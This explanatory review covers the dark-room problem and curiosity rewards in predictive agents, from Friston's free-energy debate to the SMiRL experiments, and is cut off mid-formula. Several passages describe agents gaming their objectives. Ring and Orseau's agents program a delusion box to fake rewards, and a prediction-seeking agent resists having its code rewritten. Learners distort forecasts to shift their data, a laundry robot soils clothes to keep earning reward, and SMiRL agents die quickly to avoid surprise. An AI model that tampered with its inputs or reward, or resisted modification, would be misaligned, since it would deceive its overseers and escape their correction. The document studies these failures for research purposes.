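# Curiosity Rewards and the Dark-Room Problem in Predictive Agents

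## Prediction, surprise and an agent that chooses what it senses

A predictive agent learns to predict its inputs, or is rewarded for predicting them, and its actions affect which inputs it gets. A robot that forecasts its own camera images as it drives around is one example, and according to some theories, an animal brain is another. The dark-room problem is the objection that if such an agent minimises its prediction error, it should seek an unchanging environment and stay there. Critics have raised this objection against the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that brains work to keep surprise low. Curiosity rewards instead encourage an agent to seek things it cannot yet predict, but they cause other problems.

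### How a predictor learns

A predictive model takes an input and returns a guess about something it has not yet received, such as the next word of a text or whether a borrower will repay. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard set-up. The learner has a set of training examples, each of which pairs an input with its true outcome, and a loss function, which turns a guess and the true outcome into a number that is larger for worse guesses. Training searches for the version of the model with the lowest average loss on the examples. The aim is a low expected loss on new cases from the same source. The average over the examples only estimates this expected loss, so the model that does best in training is normally not quite the best one available.

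Language models fit this pattern. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and its loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) defines a good model as one whose expected loss is close to the minimum.

An outcome's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) traces the name to Myron Tribus. If a weather model gives rain a probability of 1/8 and it rains, the surprisal is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If the model had given rain a probability of 1/2, the surprisal would be 1 bit, and if it had been certain of rain, 0. Surprisal therefore depends on both the outcome and the model. The probability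 of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source's outcomes under the source's true probabilities. If a coin lands 1 three times in four, a 1 has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and a 0 has 2 bits, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits per toss. No predictor of this coin can have a lower average surprisal. A model that wrongly treats the coin as fair has a surprisal of 1 bit on every toss. The excess of 0.189 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Mazor and colleagues state the general rule that expected loss equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence of the model from the data. Better modelling can reduce the divergence to zero, but it cannot reduce the entropy.

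Prediction error is the mismatch between predicted and actual input. Surprisal and squared distance are two ways to measure it. If a model predicts 0.75 for the coin above and the coin shows 0, the squared error is 0.75² = 0.5625, while the surprisal was 2 bits. Two predictions can have the same squared error but different surprisals. Suppose two forecasters both predict 20 degrees, one much more confidently than the other, and the day reaches 26. Both have a squared error of 36, but the confident forecaster has a much larger surprisal because they gave 26 degrees a much smaller probability.

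*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from neuroscience and psychology. Some compare the observation with a single best guess, as squared error does. Others, including surprisal, use the probability that the model gave to the observation. A third group measures how far the observation changed the agent's beliefs, a different quantity called information gain. From here on, "surprise" means surprisal. Barto and colleagues distinguish surprise from novelty, which they tie to memory. A stimulus is novel if the agent has not met it before, whereas surprise needs an expectation that the stimulus contradicts. For example, running into a neighbour on another continent is surprising even though the neighbour's face is familiar.

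### Fixed data and chosen data

During pretraining, when it first learns from a huge body of text, a language model is a passive predictor. The text is fixed before training starts, so the model's guesses can't change which token comes next. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the target for pretraining as the number of times a token follows a given string in the data, divided by the number of times the string occurs. If "the cat sat on the" occurs 100 times and "mat" follows it 40 times, the prediction with the lowest training loss gives "mat" a probability of 0.4. A model that gives it 0.1 can lower its loss only by moving its probabilities towards those of the data.

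A prediction can influence what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this effect and gives everyday examples. A navigation service predicts that a side road will be fastest, many drivers follow the advice, and the side road jams. A bank's model predicts that a customer will probably default, so the bank charges them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

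Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, show what this does to the idea of being good at prediction. Write D(θ) for the data that arise once model θ is in use, and Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on data D. If φ is the model in use today, the loss that a new model θ will meet after it replaces φ splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + ( Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) )

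Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's loss on current data, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The difference in parentheses is the change in the new model's loss that results from the data shifting when the model is deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call deliberately lowering that difference steering. The equation is a tautology, as they say, but a useful one. A passive predictor doesn't affect the data, so the difference is always zero and learning is the only way to lower the loss.

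*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) makes the same point about a recommendation system scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easy to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a tiny prediction problem to isolate the second route. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, both with a mean of zero, and is penalized by the squared error on each. B always has a variance of 1. A has a variance of σ², except that it is zero whenever the learner's previous forecast for B was above 0.5.

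The accurate forecast is zero for both numbers, which gives an average loss of 1 + σ² per step. A forecast just above 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the loss but eliminates the error on A at the next step. With σ² = 1, the learner that distorts its forecasts for B has an average loss of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for the accurate learner.

Whether a learner finds this trick depends on how it learns. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the forecasts to reduce the current error, stayed with the accurate answer. When Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that ran many learners and copied those with the lowest error after an interval of steps, the learners often came to make the distorted forecasts instead. The outer loop compares learners after the data have shifted, so its scores include the benefit of the shift.

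In these examples the prediction itself changes the world. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat this as a special case of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice, in which each action changes the state of the world and the state governs what comes next. In their basic set-up, the only action is to put a model into use, and the world's reaction does not depend on earlier models. An agent with a body or a movable camera determines its next input through its actions, even if its predictions change nothing. It can lower its prediction error without changing its model by pointing the camera at something the model already predicts well.

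### Reward and planning horizon

Designers usually set an agent's aim through a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Most rewards come from a task, such as scoring points in a game or moving a parcel to the right shelf. An intrinsic reward is instead calculated from the agent's own model or experience. For example, surprisal can be used as a simple curiosity bonus. Reversing its sign produces a surprise-minimising agent, which receives the most reward for inputs that are probable under its model.

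An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually sets this horizon by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic.

Whether an agent benefits from steering depends on its horizon. In the problem with A and B, the distorted forecast increases the loss by 0.25 now and reduces it by σ² one step later, so it is worth making only if γσ² exceeds 0.25. This never holds for a myopic learner, which has γ = 0. Krueger and colleagues therefore treat myopia as a possible safeguard, though it proved hard to guarantee in practice. In a game that rewards cooperation with one's future self, some learners with γ = 0 still learned the cooperative strategy. The safeguard also assumes that a choice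 affects only later data. If an agent picks its next input and the reward depends on that input, even a myopic agent has a reason to prefer some inputs over others.

### A world with three rooms

A small invented world with three rooms lets us compare different rewards by calculation. At each step, the agent chooses a room and receives one digit from it, 0 or 1.

The dark room always shows 0. The static room shows the result of a new fair coin toss at each step. The workshop also shows coin tosses, but its coin has a fixed chance of giving a 1, which is either 0.1 or 0.9. The agent knows all these rules but not which of the two values is correct, and it starts by giving each a probability of one half.

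In the dark room, the agent gives 0 a probability of 1, so the surprisal of the first observation is 0 bits. In the static room, either digit has a probability of ½, so the surprisal is 1 bit. In the workshop, the agent averages over the two possible coins, and the chance of a 1 is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = ½, so the surprisal is also 1 bit.

The static room and the workshop are therefore equally surprising on the first visit, but the workshop becomes less surprising as the agent learns which coin is in use. If the first toss is a 1, the probability that the coin is the one favouring 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of another 1 becomes 0.82, and the average surprisal of the next toss drops to 0.680 bits. Once the agent knows the coin, the common digit has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and the rare one 3.322, for an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. The static room remains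 at 1 bit however long the agent watches. Squared error behaves in the same way here. It is 0 in the dark room and 0.25 in the static room, and in the workshop it falls from 0.25 to an average of 0.09.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty comes from randomness that no further data would remove. Epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, as they would for the coin. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no such source would tell them how the coin will land.

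The usual way to measure the reducible part is to take the current average surprisal and subtract the average surprisal that would remain for an observer who knew the hidden fact. For the workshop's first toss, this gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

| Room | Average surprisal of the first observation | Reducible part | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Static room | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
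| Workshop | 1 bit | 0.531 | 0.469 |

The division in the table is not absolute. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it depends on how the problem is set up, since an extra measurement can make apparent randomness predictable. For example, an agent with a sensor on the hand that throws a real coin might be able to partly predict the toss. In the static room, the toss is irreducibly random by assumption.

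"More data" is also ambiguous, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a construction that matches the static room and the workshop almost exactly. All the training data come from a fair coin, and the question concerns a second coin with an unknown bias. Tosses of the fair coin carry no information about the second one, so even a million of them leave the uncertainty about it unchanged. If the second coin's bias is either 0.1 or 0.9, Young's bound puts the reducible part of the uncertainty below 0.01 bits after ten tosses of that coin. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to the kinds of data a learner can obtain. A passive predictor that sees only data from the static room therefore keeps its 0.531 bits of ignorance about the workshop indefinitely, while an agent that can walk into the workshop can collect the data that reduce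 it.

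## Why minimising prediction error can favour a dark room

An agent that can walk into the workshop does not necessarily have a reason to go there. Even when it knows the coin, each toss has an average surprisal of 0.469 bits, whereas the dark room's digits have none. If the agent's only aim is a low prediction error, it should stay in the dark. The general argument has four premises:

1. A low prediction error is the agent's whole objective.
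2. The agent chooses its inputs.
3. The agent fits its model to whatever it senses.
4. The agent can reach a monotonous state and stay in it.

If all four conditions hold, the agent's model learns to predict the monotonous state almost perfectly, and no other state gives a noticeably lower prediction error. The agent therefore goes to that state and stays there.

Critics of surprise-based theories of the brain take the argument a step further, as Sims (2017) explains in *The Problems with Prediction*. An animal that sought out a dark room would find no food or mates there, and its line would die out. Animals plainly do not live like this, so the critics conclude that something other than surprise minimisation must drive their actions. The same contradiction does not arise for an artificial agent, because a designer could build a machine that sits in the dark.

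### The argument in the three rooms

For a surprise-minimising agent, the dark room gives a reward of 0 at every step, which is the maximum. The other two rooms give a lower average reward however much the agent learns, so the dark room is the best choice at any planning horizon.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, question whether the prospect of lower prediction error later can explain all exploration. People ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and it is unclear that all such activities make them better predictors in the long run. In the three rooms, that prospect gives the agent no reason to explore the workshop, because nothing it could learn there would bring its error below zero.

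The example assumes that the agent already knows the dark room always shows 0. If the agent instead has to learn this, it could use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives another zero a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n zeros in a row. The surprisals are then 1 bit, 0.585, 0.415 and so on, and they add up to log₂(n + 1) after n steps. Over 100 steps, the total surprisal in the dark room is 6.7 bits, which is still lower than the 100 bits in the static room and the average of at least 46.9 bits in the workshop.

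### What happens when a premise fails

Adding a task reward to the objective can get the agent out of the dark room if the reward is large enough. Suppose each visit to the workshop also earns a task reward of 0.6, on the same scale as the bits of surprisal. An agent that knows the coin gains 0.6 − 0.469 = 0.131 per visit on average. An agent that doesn't know it loses 0.4 on the first visit, so a myopic agent never goes. A patient agent does go, because learning which of two equally likely coins is in use adds at most 1 bit of extra surprisal in total, and the expected gains exceed this by the eighth visit at the latest. If the task reward is below 0.469, even the patient agent stays in the dark room.

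A task reward doesn't keep an agent out of the dark room either if the agent never completes the task. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave language-model agents a task reward plus a small reward for predicting their next observation. Under a standard way of normalising rewards, runs on the ALFWorld benchmark ended with perfect predictions and no completed tasks.

A passive predictor has no influence on its inputs, so it can lower its error only by learning. But even an agent without a body can easily start to influence its inputs, as Krueger and colleagues showed in their experiment.

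The third premise fails if the agent has an expectation that it never revises. Suppose it always gives a 1 a probability of 0.9, whichever room it is in. Its prediction error is then 3.322 bits at each step in the dark room, compared with an average of 1.737 in the static room and 0.469 in the workshop if the workshop's coin favours 1, so this agent leaves the dark. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) studies the problem with a simulated agent and attributes the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent whose model is biased towards the conditions it needs would not be drawn to the dark. Designers who want an accurate model still face the original problem. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that prefers whatever its current world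 model predicts well, and concludes that it would stay in the region where it expects the least surprise.

If the agent can't reach a monotonous state, minimising prediction error favours learning. Without the dark room, the agent must choose between the static room and the workshop, which each produce 1 bit of error on the first visit. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted error from staying forever is 10 bits in the static room and between 4.7 and 5.7 bits in the workshop. Any agent that looks ahead therefore picks the workshop, and it learns about the coin as a side effect.

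The agent might also reach a dark room but be unable to stay because it runs out of food or battery charge. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes experiments in which scarce resources make otherwise stable habits unsustainable, to test whether this keeps agents with intrinsic rewards active. However, hunger is very predictable for someone lying in the dark, as Sun and Firestone point out, so it adds little prediction error and gives a pure error-minimiser no reason to leave.

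Whether the threat of starvation changes the agent's behaviour depends on how the designer defines the reward. If the designer penalises surprisal at each step and stops counting when the agent dies, death adds no penalty. If the agent instead receives a point for each correct prediction, it loses all future points by dying, so it has a reason to go out for food, after which it would return to the dark.

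### Thornton's puzzles and the 2012 dialogue

The objection grew out of a debate about Friston's free-energy principle, the claim that living things perceive and act to minimise a quantity called free energy. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Friston uses it because, he argues, an organism can calculate free energy but cannot calculate surprise directly.

*Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (2010), Chris Thornton's short comment on one of Friston's articles, does not mention a dark room. Thornton's main objection is that nothing in the theory determines which causes a brain can represent. Friston had suggested that systems do well if their internal structure matches that of their environment. Thornton finds this circular, since it seems that an agent can form a matching structure only if it already has one. Thornton also argues that the explanation comes from the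 idea of minimising surprise, and that free energy adds nothing clear to it. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010), Friston replies that prior beliefs settle ambiguous cases and that natural selection can shape the form of the model.

The dark room appears two years later in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), which the two wrote with Andy Clark. The paper presents their disagreement as a conversation in which Thornton is the information theorist, Friston the physicist and Clark the philosopher.

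The theorist starts from the fact that surprise depends on an interpretation. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch can remove the surprise by deciding that this is an athletics meeting. But the scene was surprising only because they expected football, so surprise minimisation presupposes an interpretation and cannot also explain where interpretations come from. One way out is to suppose that agents do not interpret their senses at all, and that the probabilities are just the frequencies of the raw data. This is the third premise in its purest form, and it implies the absurd result that the agent should block its senses, or find the nearest dark room and never move again.

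The theory therefore faces a dilemma. If it allows agents any model at all, every behaviour reduces surprise under some model, and the theory is true by definition. If it rules out substantive models, it has real content but predicts that animals will behave very stupidly.

In the 2012 dialogue, the theorist illustrates the first half of the dilemma with four camera robots at a football ground. All four minimise surprise, but they respond differently to a blob of pink pixels in the corner of the image because they assign probabilities differently. MIN1 assigns probabilities to solid objects under natural light, rates pink as slightly unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. MIN2 uses the statistics of the image itself, in which blobs are normal, so it does nothing. MIN3 expects texture everywhere, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.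 MIN4 models the world roughly as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston replies that evolution has given animals models that expect a rich environment, so they find a dark room surprising. He accepts that the theory contains a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection. Sun and Firestone doubt that this reply is enough. They think the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave is either false or trivially true, and they compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding.

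Sims separates three complaints that are often given the same name. The negative problem is that surprise minimisation seems to require avoiding all stimulation. The positive problem is that, even with a suitable model, minimising surprise doesn't seem to produce play or exploration. The triviality problem is that the theory may have no empirical content. A theorist can solve the negative problem by allowing other motives, but this gives up the claim that surprise minimisation explains everything. Appealing to the animal's model also solves it, but raises the other two problems. The debate continues in a review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, which quotes a recent version of the objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and answers it, as Friston does, by making surprise relative to a model.

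The charge that the theory is empty is serious when applied to brains, because nobody can write down an animal's model in advance and a theorist can always adjust it to fit the behaviour. The charge is much weaker for an artificial agent, because its designer has specified the objective and the learning rule, so whether it will seek a dark room has a definite answer.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, reach a similar result from the theory of idealised agents. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent considers every computable environment q that fits its history of actions and observations h. It starts by giving each environment a prior weight ρ(q), which in AIXI itself is larger for environments that a shorter program can generate. ρ(h) is the combined weight of all the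 environments that are still consistent with the history. The value of a history is

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, and w is a horizon weight that sets how much each step counts. The second term is the expected value of the best next action a over the observations o that might follow. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in u and w.

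| Agent | Utility u(h) | Steps that count | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | A fixed number of coming steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, with the weight halving at each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | A fixed number of coming steps, equally | Yes |
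| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | One step in the distant future | No |

The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The box uses the program to transform the environment's output before the agent observes it. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any way a capable agent might tamper with its own inputs.

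The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show it the maximum reward at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so if it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, where r is the average reward it expects without the box, and may do so at lower probabilities. For r = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeking agent uses the box if faking the observations that satisfy its goal takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. If faking them takes 3 steps and achieving the goal takes 10, a probability of 1/128 that the box exists is enough.

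Each wrong prediction by a prediction-seeking agent eliminates at least half of the remaining weight of the possible environments, so learning that q is the true environment takes about −log₂ ρ(q) errors, a large number if the world is complex. Learning only that the world contains a delusion box takes fewer errors, because many possible environments contain one and their combined weight is larger than that of the true environment alone. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰. The agent then needs about 20 errors to become convinced that there is a box and about 1,000 to learn the world. Once convinced, it programs the box to replace its real observations with a predictable sequence, because the real ones could only cause more errors.

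The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim. Its utility increases as ρ(h) falls, that is, as its observations rule out more environments. A sequence the agent programmed itself would look the same in every environment with a box, so observing it can't distinguish these environments. In the invented example, ρ(h) would never fall below 2⁻²⁰ while the agent relied on the box, but real observations could bring it down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the agent does better by observing the world.

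Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. They assume that the agents, which are not computable, have explored enough to suspect that a box exists. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent is narrower than the others. They argue only that an agent that already knows the true environment will not use the box consistently, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

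Ring and Orseau then drop the assumption that the agents are immortal and let the environment rewrite an agent's code. The prediction-seeking agent now has a reason to protect itself, since a rewritten version might stop using the box and start making errors. But while it is using the box, it receives no information about the world and can't see threats coming. To survive longer it has to look outside, which means making prediction errors. They call this the agent's "cruel dilemma" and think that it may well still find the box appealing.

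### Three ways to lower error without learning

Dark rooms and delusion boxes both shut out input. The world carries on as before, and the agent stops receiving news of it.

An agent can also make the world more regular. If it could glue the static room's coin to the table, the surprisal would drop from 1 bit to 0 while the agent was still watching. A recommendation system that makes its audience more predictable does the same on a larger scale. This can be worse for other people than shutting out input, because they have to live in the simplified world.

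The third way is representation collapse, in which the model's internal description of its inputs becomes the same for every input. It can occur in models that predict their own summary of the next input, not the input itself. An encoder turns each camera image x into a short list of numbers z, and a predictor uses the current z and the agent's action to guess the next one, ẑ. *CF-JEPA* (2026) gives the loss as

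L = (zₜ₊₁ − ẑₜ₊₁)²

and points out the trivial solution. If the encoder gives the same output for every image, the predictor only has to repeat that output, and the loss is zero. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) describes such constant representations as optimal for predictability but useless for planning, since a planner has to tell different states apart.

In the static room, an encoder that turned both 0 and 1 into the number 5 would leave no prediction error, although each digit would still have a surprisal of 1 bit. Collapse can therefore happen without any control over inputs, as in a passive predictor trained on fixed data. It is possible because the model produces its own prediction targets. A model that had to predict the digits themselves couldn't reduce its error this way.

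Engineers have several ways to prevent the encoder from collapsing to a constant output. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the predictor has to learn faster than the encoder, and that updates to the encoder have to treat the target as fixed. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) instead requires the representation to contain enough information to recover the agent's actions, which a constant cannot do. *VJEPA* (2026) offers a proof that a constant encoding of the context, the part of the input from which the model predicts, cannot be optimal for its own design. The proof assumes that the encoding of the target still carries information, so it doesn't cover the case where both encodings have collapsed.

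Low loss is not evidence that these measures have worked. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) notes that with common safeguards, collapsed and healthy encoders can have nearly identical training curves. It recommends testing whether a simple probe can read facts about the world from the representation.

A representation can also lose one important thing and keep the rest. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a task with two balls, where the agent controls one and needs that ball's position most for planning. Training included a safeguard against collapse, and the representations of different images remained distinct. Distances between them had a correlation of 0.40 with differences in the other ball's position, but almost none (−0.0008) with differences in the controlled ball's position.

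### Does the argument extend to every internal reward?

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) extends the dark-room problem to any agent that maximises an internal reward. Chen argues that a knowledgeable agent that finds a highly rewarding state will try to stay in it, which makes that state the agent's dark room. Chen's example is a laundry robot that earns internal reward by cleaning dirty clothes and starts to soil clean ones so that it can keep washing. Chen compares this case to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible, and uses the problem to argue against defining intelligence as reward maximisation.

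The extension does not hold as stated. The laundry robot exploits a badly chosen reward, which is a real problem, but it does so by repeatedly soiling and washing clothes. It would earn nothing by sitting in an unchanging room with a pile of clean clothes.

Some internal rewards also run out as the agent collects them in one place. If the reward is information gain, the expected reward in the workshop is 0.531 bits for the first toss and 0.211 for the second. It shrinks towards zero as the agent learns the coin's bias, so the agent has no reason to settle there. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which also has an internal reward, is a similar counterexample.

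*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a contrasting argument, that optimal agents tend to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, such as permanent shutdown. An agent in such a state has given up all its other options, so only a very particular reward function would make an optimal agent choose it. The comparison with a dark room is loose, since an agent can usually leave a room. But the argument does suggest that a preference for an unchanging state is particular to certain rewards, such as low prediction error.

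A weaker version of Chen's claim is correct. If the reward depends only on the current state, and the agent can reach the best state and stay there, a sufficiently patient agent will do so. That state could be noisy, busy or even useful to the designer, and it has to be monotonous only if the reward measures predictability.

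## How surprise-minimising agents behave in experiments

An agent can't settle in a dark room if something keeps disturbing it. In *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) placed agents in simulated worlds with such disturbances and rewarded them only for reaching states they had come to expect. Without seeing any score, the agents learned to play Tetris, dodge fireballs and keep their balance. Some also learned to avoid surprise by losing the game as fast as possible.

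### How SMiRL works

Training consists of episodes, such as games of Tetris, and the agent repeats the same cycle at every step of an episode:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state s.
2. The agent receives the reward log p(s), where p is its current estimate of how probable each state is. This is the surprisal of the new state with its sign reversed.
3. The agent adds s to its record of the episode and refits p to the whole record.

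The record restarts with each episode. The estimate p, called a density, can be very simple. In Tetris it is a separate probability for each square of the board, equal to the share of boards so far in which that square was filled. If a square was filled in one of the ten boards so far, it adds 0.152 bits of surprisal if it is empty on the next board and 3.322 bits if it is filled. The surprisal of the board is the sum over its squares. For Doom images and robot bodies, the density is a bell curve for each measurement, with the mean and variance of that measurement over the episode so far.

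The same state can therefore earn a low reward early in an episode and a high one later. Berseth and colleagues deal with this by giving the policy the state, the density's parameters and the number of steps so far. The reward then depends only on things the policy can observe, as standard reinforcement-learning algorithms require. The agent can also plan for how its expectations will change. If it stays in an unfamiliar place long enough, the density adapts and the place becomes familiar, so accepting high surprisal for a short time can increase its total reward.

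### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a cliff

The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces of three squares. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent penalised for losing. Clearing rows keeps the board close to the few low patterns that are already probable under the density. Berseth and colleagues also tried ICM and RND, two curiosity methods that reward inputs the agent's networks predict badly. Those agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse during training.

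The results were similar in two scenarios from VizDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge, since explosions produce unusual images. The curiosity agents again did worse as training went on.

The robot tasks used a simulated two-legged humanoid. In one task it started at the edge of a cliff, moving forward at 1 metre per second. In another it stood on a thin pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. In a third it had to stay on a small platform that carried it backwards. The agent observed its joint angles and the speeds of its limbs, which take irregular values during a fall. SMiRL agents braced themselves against the ground at the cliff edge and stayed on the pedestal. The curiosity agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal because falling gave them more varied inputs. On the moving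 platform, they rolled around.

Adding SMiRL to a task reward sped up learning in Tetris and Doom, and it reduced the number of falls when the humanoid was learning to walk. Walking improved faster still when the density started out with eight recordings of walking, as if the agent had already experienced them. The starting density can serve as a goal because it sets what the agent expects. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues started the density with a picture of a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to imitate the picture.

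Some of these results depended on blocking easier ways to avoid surprise. In VizDoom, agents learned to die as soon as possible because each new game began with a similar scene, so Berseth and colleagues had to turn on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked pieces into a single tower. Every reward in this version is zero or negative, so a short game also loses less reward than a long one. The fix was to clear the board after a loss but let the episode and its record continue.

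### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues call an environment stable if the agent stays within a narrow range of states unless it acts in a coordinated way. In an unstable environment, disruptive events produce new states even if the agent does nothing purposeful.

Suppose the lamp in the dark room comes on at random half the time unless the agent holds down a switch. An idle agent has a surprisal of 1 bit per step, and one that holds the switch down has a surprisal of zero. An agent that minimises surprise therefore learns to hold the switch down. If the lamp never comes on, the agent has no reason to learn about the switch.

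To measure instability, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states reached by three agents: one trained with SMiRL, one trained with RND and one that acted at random. The first two columns give each trained agent's difference in entropy from the random agent, and the third gives the sum of the two differences. A negative sum indicates an unstable environment.

| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Total |
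|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In DefendTheLine, the monsters already cause disorder. Seeking novelty adds none, but a skilled player can remove a lot. In Berzerk, a player can remove little disorder but can add a lot by seeking novelty, so the SMiRL agent does little better than random play, while the curiosity agent finds many more states. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason.

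The totals are a rough guide because they depend on how well the two trained agents did. A negative total partly reflects SMiRL's success in lowering entropy. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent ended up with more entropy than the random one, probably more because of the training than the game. Low entropy also doesn't necessarily mean good play. In Assault, the SMiRL agent hid on the left of the screen, although it was good at shooting ships from there.

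### The haunted house

In the HauntedHouse task, enemies pursue the agent through a building. The enemies can't enter one room on the far side, but the doors on the way there are in different places in each episode. Looking for the doors raises the agent's surprisal at first, and reaching the room lowers it for the rest of the episode.

An example with invented numbers shows why the search is worthwhile. Suppose that an agent experiences 1 bit of surprise per step near the enemies, 3 bits per step during the 20 steps it takes to cross the building, and 0.2 bits per step in the safe room. Staying near the enemies produces less total surprise for the first 70 steps. Over an episode of 500 steps, however, it produces 500 bits, compared with 156 for crossing, so an agent that minimises surprise over the whole episode should cross.

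The SMiRL agent nevertheless failed to reach the safe room when it trained on the surprise reward alone. It got there only after Berseth and colleagues added a novelty bonus based on how often it had visited each location. In their main text, however, they describe SMiRL as learning to search for the doors. The two accounts are consistent if the main text describes the best policy for the objective rather than what the agent learned. An agent that has never been in the safe room has no experience of how quiet it is, and random moves rarely take it through several doors in a row. The bonus rewarded each new location along the way.

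Here curiosity helped the agent find a better refuge, and the agent still ended up somewhere quiet. The two rewards don't cancel out because the SMiRL density covers only the current episode, while the novelty bonus counts visits across all of training. The same combination gave the humanoid a better walking gait on the moving platform, but it brought no further benefit on the cliff or the pedestal.

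### Choosing between more and less surprise

If some worlds call for less surprise and others for more, an agent could try to work out which kind it is in. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built one that does. It first measures the entropy H_random of the states that a random agent visits. At the start of each episode it then chooses whether to minimise or maximise surprise, and at the end it scores the choice by

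f = |H − H_random| / |H_random|

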